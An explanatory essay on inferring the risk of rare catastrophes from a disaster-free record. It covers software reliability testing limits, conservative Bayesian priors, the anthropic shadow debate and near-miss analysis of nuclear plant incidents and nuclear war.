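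Testing software for long enough to show that it meets the target is impractical. With no prior information, software must run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, before we can give it an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. The rule of three requires three times as much testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time for a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

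Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around this, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An engineer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours can't conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure unless they more or less believed that before testing.

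Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli imagine that the true rate of joint failure is one in ten million hours, because different programmers make similar mistakes. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions failed independently and that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

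The software may still be safe. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable, but people learned this only after very many copies had been in use. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but running a simulation for longer doesn't show whether it can be trusted.

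### Choosing the worst prior on purpose

Since the prior matters so much, later researchers looked for a way to assume less about it. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use a version with a single input, the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability *q* each time it is used. After a number of safe uses (*past*), the chance of getting through a further number (*future*) is at least the lowest value, over all possible *q*, of

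[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

A very large *q* would probably have caused a failure already, and a very small one poses little future threat, so the worst value lies in between. An assessor who starts out 92% sure that there is no fault can be 95% confident of safe operation for five times the length of the record. An assessor who starts out 50% sure can be that confident for only a fifth of the record's length.

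A guarantee that covers the worst case can require a much longer record. Salako and Muhammad asked how many failure-free uses would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 would also be failure-free. With Laplace's uniform prior, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rate and assumed the worst within each range, the answer was 46,861.

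Strong prior beliefs can shorten a test, but they need justification. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as the average American driver. A conservative Bayesian analysis reduced this to 69 million, but only for someone already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than required. The single-input version is no use for nuclear war, because nobody can seriously claim that nuclear war is impossible. If *P* is zero, the guaranteed chance of future safety is also zero, however long the record.

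The method is more useful for deciding how quickly to expand. An aircraft type may make only about 1,000 flights before certification but hundreds of millions over its lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how confidence can grow in stages. The tests need only justify the first six months with a few aircraft, and those months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. But a growing fleet reaches the justified amount of use sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so a record that justifies five times as much future use covers only about 1.45 (√6 − 1) times as many years as the record itself.

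Airlines can ground the other aircraft after an early crash. If a technology's first serious failure could kill everyone, starting with a small deployment is safer only if a failure at that scale would also do less harm.

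## Does our own survival hide the danger from us?

Nobody can find evidence of a terminal catastrophe in their own planet's past, because nobody would have survived it. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past catastrophes hidden from survivors in this way. Several researchers have argued that it makes survivors underestimate the danger, much as interviewing only people who have reached 100 would make smoking look safe. If so, a clean record is weaker evidence than Laplace's rule and similar methods assume, and it is no evidence at all about an event that nobody could survive. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is mistaken. Thomas has the better argument, though it depends on a disputed principle about when beliefs should match known chances.

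### Earth as a lucky planet

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that disasters big enough to end it are extremely rare. Observers always find that their own planet has survived so far, however many other planets have not. Even if a typical region of space lost all its life every 10,000 years, we could be living in one that had been extremely lucky, and we should then expect a disaster to end life here soon.

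One disaster they had in mind was vacuum decay, in which space would drop into a lower-energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might set it off. A report on the collider's safety had concluded that natural events such as cosmic ray collisions were far more likely than the collider to cause such a disaster. That conclusion is reassuring only if the Earth's long survival shows that the natural events are harmless.

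Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that people could have found whether or not catastrophes were common. For black holes and similar hazards they used other planets and old stars, which are still there. Vacuum decay is harder, because light from a destroyed region would arrive at the same moment as the destruction. For this they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have lasted long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on older ones. Among planets with observers, the share that formed at time *t* would be proportional to

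f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form and τ is the average time between catastrophes in one region. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one in a thousand of these planets would have formed as late as the Earth did. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that sterilising events happen at most about once per billion years.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent found an error in this argument. Most catastrophes can strike a planet only after it exists. If they strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate. The exponential factor makes sense only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from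 forming, such as vacuum decay but not an asteroid strike. In the 18 December 2005 version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for finding loopholes in the first version. They use the formation date there to limit the rate of vacuum decay and rely on other evidence for the other catastrophes.

Kent's other objection still applies to that version. Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion, assuming that natural events would trigger such a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. Kent replied that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supported a factor of only ten, which would raise the upper limit to one in ten billion. He also doubted that even one in a trillion was reassuringly small, because the loss would include all future generations.

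### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, put the general argument into a simple model, which reappears in Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), *Anthropic shadow*. Let *P* be the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some period, and *Q* the chance that humans survive it. Suppose *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 will have an eruption, and people will survive on 50 of those. The other 500 will have no eruption. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and on only 50 of these, or one in 11, will geologists find an eruption. In general,

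chance that survivors find an eruption = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of an eruption, one in two, is 5.5 times the one in 11 that survivors should expect to find. This factor is larger for deadlier eruptions and grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. When *Q* is zero, no survivor ever finds an eruption, whatever *P* is. Thomas quotes Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom as writing that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity.

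Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worried about the same bias but found it to be small. They started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards cause extinction at a constant annual rate *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so they considered a higher rate almost impossible. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the rate that gives a 10% chance to one in 870,000.

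These limits apply only to natural hazards that have stayed constant or declined. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if only one in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would, on his estimate, have been more than four times their most cautious limit.

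They then asked how the limits would change if a species takes a long time to develop language, writing and science, since a species that died out early would never have studied its own record. When they modelled the last step towards science as a chance event that could happen in any year, the limits rose by less than a factor of two, however improbable the step was. On a very dangerous planet, the few species that became scientific would have done so quickly, before anything killed them, and would find only a short history behind them. Our long history would therefore still be surprising if the danger were high.

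The limits fail only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Every scientific species would then find that it had a long history, so finding one would not rule anything out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a fixed timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were already making art and advanced tools up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

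The idea also spread outside academic journals. The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible, has an entry called *anthropic shadow* that presents the bias as a fact. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* was doubtful, writing that they had drawn a causal diagram and couldn't see how the effect was possible. Alexey Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, recalls a suggestion from 2008 that the shadow explained a run of faults at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. On this view, people would survive only in worlds where the machine broke down, but the collider then ran for about ten years.

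### Jack, Jill and a quiet dog

Thomas accepts that survivors will usually find fewer eruptions than the true chance, *P*, would suggest. But the calculation predicts the record from a given *P*, whereas survivors want to infer *P* from the record.

Thomas imagines Jack, who belongs to a late generation on Earth. Before each generation there is a chance *P* of an eruption. Jack knows how deadly eruptions are, and has found that they happened before a fraction *f* of the generations so far, though none killed everyone. Thomas claims that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that *P* is close to *f*, just as someone who flips a coin many times should be confident that the chance of heads is close to the share of flips that landed heads.

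The argument compares a volcano to a coin. Jacob is flipping the coin to find out how biased it is. His dog Gemma gets excited by portraits, so whenever she sees heads there is a known chance that she will bark, but she stays quiet throughout. Suppose there were ten heads and a 90% chance of a bark each time. The chance of ten silences is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence shouldn't change his estimate of the bias. Heads represents an eruption, and a bark represents a fatal one.

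Now suppose that Jill lives on Mars, where there are no dangerous volcanoes, and studies the Earth from there. She could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, but she finds that none has. Her position is like Jacob's, so she should also conclude that *P* is close to *f*.

Jack could not have discovered a fatal eruption, but Thomas argues that this makes no difference. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about eruptions, the history of both planets, and the existence of a Jack and a Jill. The only important thing left for each to learn is which of the two they are. Thomas holds that, whatever *P* is, each is equally likely to be Jack or Jill, so finding out which cannot change their estimate of *P*.

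People who believe in the shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only big fish this way learns almost nothing about small ones. But if she knows that the designer made the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could never have caught any. Thomas makes the same point about diet. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat Mediterranean food, their age proves nothing about the food. It would be good evidence if he had picked them at random from young people who eat that food and all ten had reached 100. Similarly, the existence of Jack's generation is evidence that eruptions are rare, because a late generation is more likely to exist if they are.

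A similar question comes up about the origin of life. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that this doesn't explain why a world with life exists at all.

### What the earlier calculations leave out

Suppose each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and Jack looks back over 11 periods and finds one eruption. According to the shadow argument, survivors should expect exactly this record if the true chance of an eruption in each period is one in two. The table compares that hypothesis with a chance of one in 11.

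| Evidence | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that people survived | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

Among people who have survived, finding one eruption favours the higher chance, but survival itself favours the lower chance far more strongly. The factor of 5.5 leaves out this stronger evidence. The table also shows why two seemingly contradictory statements are both true. If *P* is one in two, survivors should expect to find eruptions in about one period in 11, yet survivors who find eruptions at that rate should conclude that *P* is about one in 11.

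Thomas calls the mistake *base-rate neglect*. A more familiar case is a doctor who is 99.9% sure that a patient has a disease, then sees a negative result on a test that misses only 1% of cases and is always negative for healthy people. The result is strong evidence against the disease, but the doctor should still be about 91% sure that the patient has it. In Ćirković's example, finding one eruption is like the test result, and the evidence from survival is like what the doctor already knew.

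Thomas finds a version of this mistake in the other papers too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it for granted that our species survived long enough to produce scientists, and ask only what the rest of the record adds. In the extreme case where science needs the full 200,000 years, nothing is left to add. If we count all the evidence instead, its probability is

(chance that scientists have appeared by now, if the species is still alive) × e^(−μt)

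For natural hazards, the part in brackets doesn't depend on the extinction rate *μ*, so it cancels when we compare rates. This leaves e^(−μt), the formula they used before correcting for bias, so their original limits stand even if science always takes a fixed time.

Tegmark and Bostrom similarly take the existence of observers as given and use only how late the Earth formed. Thomas points out that we also know 13.7 billion years have passed without vacuum decay here. Used directly, that fact gives a lower limit of 4.5 billion years on the average time between such events, with 95% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives 2.5 billion, so their correction for survival made the limit weaker than it needed to be.

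An estimate of zero is too low if there is any risk at all. We would make the same error if a coin landed tails 1,000 times in a row and we estimated its chance of heads as zero. Our survival doesn't depend on the coin, so this kind of underestimate can occur without any effect from survival.

### Five quiet periods

The disagreement is clearest when every event is certain to kill everyone. Suppose the chance of such an event is either 1% or 50% per period, both seem equally likely at first, and five periods have passed quietly. The chance of five quiet periods is 0.99⁵, or 95%, if the risk is 1%, and 0.5⁵, or 3%, if it is 50%, so ordinary updating favours the lower risk by about 30 to 1. On the shadow view, anyone able to ask the question was bound to find five quiet periods, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

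With ordinary updating, the chance of a catastrophe in the next period is about 2.6%, compared with about 25% on the shadow view.

Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones. After five periods there will be people on about 951 of the safe planets and 31 of the dangerous ones. About 97% of the inhabited planets will then be safe, so people who say there is a 97% chance that their planet is safe will be well calibrated, and people who say 50% will not. Now suppose they could swap their planet for one of the other kind, without knowing which kind they had. Those who stayed would face a 2.6% risk in the next period, and those who swapped would face a 48% risk. Yet the shadow view implies that they shouldn't care whether they stay or swap.

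These survivors have learned much less about planets in general than about their own. Half of all the planets were dangerous to begin with, but someone who looked only at her own quiet history couldn't tell. A reader discussing Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that most planets can't support life, and that we live on a habitable one only because we couldn't exist anywhere else. The reader asked why the same reasoning doesn't apply to catastrophes. The economist Philip Trammell replied in September 2024 that it would be a mistake to infer from the Earth's history that other planets are hospitable, but that as time passes we do gain evidence that ours is.

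So Ćirković was partly right. His 2007 paper was mainly about whether Earth's history is typical of habitable planets, and one planet's record can't settle that. But it is a mistake to conclude that the record is no guide to the danger on Earth.

### When a belief should match a known chance

A more contested step in Thomas's argument is the move from the case of Jacob's dog to the case of Jill. A bark doesn't change how many people will ever exist, but a fatal eruption does, and some theories of probability treat this difference as important.

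Suppose ten people will exist if a fair coin lands heads, and 100 if it lands tails. Jacob exists either way, but he has forgotten who he is and knows only that he is one of these people. If he thinks heads has a 50% chance, his confidence in heads should rise to 91% when he remembers that he is Jacob, because he had a one in ten chance of being Jacob after heads and only one in 100 after tails. For his confidence to be 50% after he remembers, it has to be only 9% before. So it can match the coin's known 50% chance before or after he remembers, but not both.

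Thomas holds that in normal situations, when people know who they are, their beliefs should match known chances. Thomas thinks it matters much less what someone should believe in the bizarre situation of not knowing who they are, and expects other philosophers to dispute this view. But the alternative is awkward, because we would have to work out how a coin flip affects the future population before we could say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

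Philosophers have two main rules for such cases, and Jessica Taylor explains both in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if someone had picked a possible world according to its probability, then picked you at random from its observers. The *self-indication assumption* also makes each world more likely in proportion to its number of observers. In the coin example, Jacob starts at 9% for heads under self-indication and ends at 50%, which is Thomas's answer. Under self-sampling, he starts at 50% and ends at 91%.

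Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be a billion or a trillion, and you find that you are among the first billion. Self-sampling then makes the smaller total 1,000 times as likely as the larger one. This *doomsday argument* would lead people to expect an early end for humanity even without evidence of a particular danger. Self-indication cancels that effect, but it also favours any theory on which the universe contains more people, for that reason alone.

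Taylor found by calculation that self-sampling doesn't support the anthropic shadow, although she and many others had assumed it did. Her example is a single world that may go through a cold war. If its people and politics are dangerous, a cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction; otherwise the chance is 10%. Survivors of a cold war should favour the less dangerous world by 90 to 1 under either rule, because the chance of surviving is 90% in that world and 1% in the other. The rules can give different answers only if the worlds that remain possible contain different numbers of people.

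They do disagree in one important case. Suppose the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets, and all of them face the same unknown risk, as they might with vacuum decay. Some people somewhere will then survive five periods whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Self-sampling also requires a choice of *reference class*, the group of observers from which you count yourself as a random pick. If every planet has the same population in each period until its catastrophe, the results are:

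| Rule | What five quiet periods favour |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1% risk, by 30 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone who has lived up to this period | 1% risk, by 10 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from people alive in this period only | Neither |
| Self-sampling from everyone who will ever live | 50% risk, by 1.6 to 1 |

Only self-sampling from people alive in the same period gives the shadow view's answer that a quiet past is no evidence. Trammell argued in the forum discussion that this answer requires picking a time first and then a world, and he doubted that anyone endorsed such a rule. The pessimistic result in the last row is the doomsday argument again. It arises because a dangerous universe has a shorter future, not because catastrophes are missing from the record.

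Turchin comes close to endorsing the narrow group. He wants to count only people who understand ideas like the anthropic shadow, and they have existed for about 50 years. He uses this to reject the reassuring conclusion of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose models allowed for observers much earlier in human history. But there is no obvious reason to stop at his definition. If a slightly different definition of who counts can raise a likelihood ratio from 1 to 10, the result depends mostly on the definition chosen.

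Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) that the choice of group doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question. On their approach, you count both the chance that someone exactly like you exists and the chance that you are the one picked. Someone born in Wales, with no other information about populations, should raise her probability that Wales has more people than the United States from 50% to 75%. By the same reasoning, your survival is some evidence that survivors make up a large share of the group. This counts against the shadow view, but it doesn't fully settle which group to use, because "everyone so far" and "everyone ever" are both large groups and lead to opposite conclusions in the table.

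Thomas's principle doesn't require choosing a reference class, which is a good reason to prefer it. Even someone who rejects the principle must assume both many planets with a shared risk and a very narrow reference class to get the shadow view's answer in this example. Eli Rose, who posted *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* to the forum for discussion, was more than 80% confident after reading it of coming to agree with it entirely. Rose said people there had often taken the shadow for granted in conversation.

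### Could a lucky past leave the world fragile?

Turchin, who wrote his paper with two anonymous co-authors, thinks the shadow matters because of what people might do next. In his example, natural disasters give a planet a 50% chance of losing all its life every 100 million years. Life on Earth would then have had about a one in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years. But it would still have a 50% chance of lasting another 100 million years, which is plenty of time for any human purpose.

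He is more worried about disasters that build up gradually. If such a disaster is long overdue and only luck has prevented it, a small human action could trigger it, as a pin bursts an overfull balloon. He calls this *anthropic fragility*, and his main example is a runaway greenhouse effect. Taking past climates at face value, he puts the tipping point between 15°C and 45°C of warming. He then divides by ten to allow for the anthropic shadow, which gives 1.5°C to 4.5°C. No climate measurement supports dividing by ten, so the lower range depends entirely on the anthropic argument.

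Turchin also tries to show that most observers could owe their existence to luck. Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets on which life has a 1% chance of surviving, and ten safe ones on which it always survives. Observers will then live on about 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones, so most of them will be in danger. This is correct, but it follows from ordinary updating. Dangerous planets were 1,000 times as common as safe ones to begin with, and among planets where life survives they are still 10 times as common. Anyone who started with good reason to think danger was that common should still be worried after updating on survival, even without an anthropic shadow.

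A balloon that hasn't burst yet is evidence about the pressures it has already withstood, but much weaker evidence about higher pressures, and weaker still about whether it would survive a pin. About 55 million years ago the Earth warmed by some 8°C and later cooled again. Turchin thinks we can't take comfort from this, because if the warming had run away nobody would be here to know. On Thomas's view, this episode is some evidence that warming of that kind doesn't run away. But Turchin also gives a better reason for caution, which is that the continents, the amount of frozen methane and the speed of warming were all different then.

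He expects some climates to regulate themselves, since a planet without such a mechanism might not stay habitable long enough to produce observers. He cautions against finding this reassuring, because self-regulation has limits and people may push the climate past them in ways that nature never did. This is another reason to study the mechanism and its limits directly, since we can't infer those limits from the length of the record.

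### A shadow that hides very little of nuclear war

For nuclear war, the dispute makes little practical difference, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could find the traces. Michael Vassar, whom Taylor cites, argues that if nuclear wars were common but usually left enough people to rebuild, most people would live after one or more of them and should expect to find evidence of mass deaths in the ground. We find no sign of an earlier nuclear war.

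Even if we accept Ćirković's correction, the estimates change very little. If one nuclear war in ten killed everyone, *Q* would be 0.9, and the correction would raise the Laplace estimate from about 1.2% a year to about 1.3%. Switching to the Jeffreys prior would change the estimate far more.

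## What can near misses tell us about the disaster that did not happen?

No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, so it looked like the safest airliner. The fleet had made so few flights that a single crash made it look like the most dangerous. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that an analysis of how such a crash could happen might well have grounded the aircraft before anyone died. The crash took four steps: a tyre burst on runway debris, it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate on slower airliners, and more than one failure in ten had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the chances of the other two steps from fuel leaks on other aircraft.

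The burst tyre was an *initiating event*, meaning a fault, accident or alarm that would lead to disaster if every barrier failed. A *barrier* is anything that stops it, whether a device, a procedure or a person. When an initiating event could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance, it is a *near miss*. The method rests on one multiplication:

disaster rate = rate of initiating events × chance that all barriers fail

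With two barriers, the last term is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*. Two generators that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 only if no single event, such as a flood, can stop both.

### How the US regulator scores an incident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that analysts give each serious incident a probability of core damage, meaning damage to the reactor's fuel. If equipment was broken while the plant ran normally, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage. If the reactor shut down or lost outside power, they calculate the chance that the incident would have damaged the core. An incident generally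 counts as a *precursor* if the result is at least one in a million.

On 10 August 2020 a storm with winds of up to about 130 miles an hour hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the safety equipment. Debris then clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of the generators. Operators bypassed the strainer, and both generators kept running until outside power returned about 25 hours after the plant had lost it.

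The analysis in NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) went roughly like this:

1. Set the chance of losing outside power to 100%, since it happened.
2. Mark the strainer as clogged, and assume that nobody could restore outside power within 12 hours.
3. Leave the generators and pumps that worked at their usual chances of failure.
4. Add up the chances of every combination of further failures that would damage the core.

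Step 3 prevents analysts from mistaking good luck for safety. The generators ran all day, but the analysts still accounted for the chance that they would fail.

The estimated chance was 8 in 10,000, with an uncertainty range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. About a third of the risk came from one sequence, in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems failed and nobody restored power within half an hour. Without the plant's portable emergency equipment, the chance would have been about ten times higher. But nobody had studied in detail how reliably staff would set that equipment up, so the model used placeholder figures for human error. Making those errors five times as likely would more than double the estimate.

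Some incidents came much closer to disaster. In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC puts the chance of core damage from the fire at 40%. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, including the one at Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

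### What a count alone can show

Now suppose we know only that there were *k* near misses in *T* years and that none became a disaster. Initiating events happened *k*/*T* times a year. The barriers held all *k* times, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/(k + 2) chance that they fail next time. Multiplying the two gives

estimated disaster rate = k / ((k + 2)T)

For the 81 years without a nuclear war, the results are:

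| Near misses | Average gap between them | Estimated chance that all barriers fail | Estimated chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 years | 25% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 8 years | 8% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.6 years | 2% | 1.2% |

Twenty-five times as many near misses only double the estimated annual risk of disaster, because each extra near miss is evidence both that danger is frequent and that the barriers are strong, and the two effects nearly cancel. However many near misses there are, the estimate never rises above 1/81, or 1.2% a year, which is almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives for the disaster-free record alone.

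The formula assumes that every near miss was equally dangerous. If we can instead estimate a separate chance of disaster for each, from *p₁* to *pₖ*, the average yearly risk over the period was about

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / T

Ten near misses in 81 years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, amount to an annual risk of 0.012%. If one of the ten had a one in three chance instead, the annual risk would be 0.42%, about 34 times higher, with the same number of near misses. Beard and colleagues cite a similar argument by the risk analyst Gordon Woo, who wants to include what near misses could have become because very rare disasters will be underrepresented in the historical record.

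### Was the last barrier designed or lucky?

To estimate those chances, we need to know which barriers failed and what stopped the disaster. In January 1961, a bomber lost a wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell to the ground. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) reports that five of the six failsafe devices on one bomb failed. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* quotes a declassified document that credits one simple low-voltage switch with preventing a disaster.

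The switch was there by design, and it worked. But if each device had an independent one in ten chance of failing in a crash, five or more of the six would fail in only about one crash in 18,000. The crash is far more likely to have disabled several at once, in which case the sixth was also much less reliable than it seemed.

Design and luck can both help avert the same disaster. In 1960 a new American radar system in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack, with "99.9 percent certainty". Officers rejected the warning partly because they had no other evidence of an attack, and they could repeat that check next time. They also thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York.

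### The submarine and the exercise

Around 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The American crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had been unable to contact Moscow for two days and weren't sure whether war had started. In one account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then consulted two other officers and surfaced instead. Some sources credit one of those officers, Vasili Arkhipov, with vetoing a launch that the other two wanted.

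The submarine's communications officer later agreed that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain, but said the crew had never come close to launching the torpedo on purpose. Baum and colleagues add that sources conflict on whether the crew had authority to launch it without an order from Moscow.

Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have fired the torpedo if the more alarming account is right, because one of the two officers he looks at wanted to. Two people are a very small sample. A 25% chance would add 0.3 percentage points to the average yearly risk over 81 years. If the communications officer is right and the chance was, say, 1%, it would add only about 0.01 percentage points. Both figures are for firing one torpedo, which might not have led to a full-scale war.

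In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer simulated a nuclear attack at a time when Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike. Soviet forces moved leaders to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert. These could have been the first steps towards war, or the precautions of a government that meant to wait and see. Historians still disagree about how worried the leaders were and how close they came to attacking. Records of what the leaders told one another might settle this, whereas the bombers' positions are consistent with either explanation.

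### Multiplying the steps to nuclear war

Hellman published an early model in 2008. It covered only a crisis like the one over Cuba, and Baum and colleagues set out its formula and inputs:

yearly rate of war = initiating events per year × P(crisis) × P(nuclear weapon used) × P(full-scale war)

Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. Hellman used 0.06 initiating events a year and a 0.33 chance that one would become a crisis. He had three events in mind, namely the Cuban crisis, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. Only the first had become a major crisis. History offered no frequencies for the last two steps, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each. The results run from 0.02% to 0.5% a year. (In his later chapter Hellman remembers the range for first use as starting at 0.01, which would lower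 the bottom result to 0.002%.)

Baum and colleagues object that the first two inputs needed ranges too, since slightly different luck could have produced one initiating event or five. Beard and colleagues criticise Hellman for openly choosing evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. Hellman has since dropped such deliberately cautious figures and now estimates the risk of a major nuclear war of any kind at about 1% a year. He thinks 10% is too high because the world had lasted 66 years since 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals. He thinks 0.1% is too low because, at one major crisis every 66 years, the world would face about 15 in a thousand years and would probably not survive them all.

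The second argument depends on how dangerous such a crisis is. If one happens every 66 years, a risk of 0.1% a year means that each has about a 6.6% chance of ending in nuclear war. People who lived through the Cuban crisis gave odds well below and well above that. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which would add only 0.015% a year. Kennedy's own odds of between one in three and even would add 0.5% to 0.8% a year, though he may have meant the odds of any war. Ruling out 0.1% and 10% still leaves a wide range between them, and 1% is just the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

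Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled another route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. They based the steps on the American warning system:

1. One type of sensor indicates an attack, and officers hold a Missile Display Conference to check it.
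2. If a second type of sensor agrees, they call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president.
4. The president decides whether to launch before the apparent attack arrives.

The model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance of passing each later step. It does this separately for calm periods and crises, and for ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorism, then adds the results. The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, and the researchers assumed that Russia's system works roughly the same way. In one version of the model, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and in another, only during a crisis.

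Estimates of the risk that a false alarm leads to a launch need to separate calm periods from crises. Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would consider launching in calm periods only if both satellites and radar detected an attack, but that in a crisis either might be enough. Suppose a false alarm has a one in a million chance of causing a launch in calm periods and a one in 1,000 chance in a crisis, and that crises take up 1% of the time. About 91% of the risk would then come from crises, and we would learn very little about it from thousands of alarms that officers handled safely on ordinary days.

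Barrett and colleagues entered the uncertain inputs as ranges, so their result is also a range. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a web page that compares such estimates, gives the upper end as 7% a year and points out that this can't have been the steady rate, because the chance of war within 70 years would then have been 99%. The years without a nuclear war are most useful for ruling out the highest rates that the model allows.

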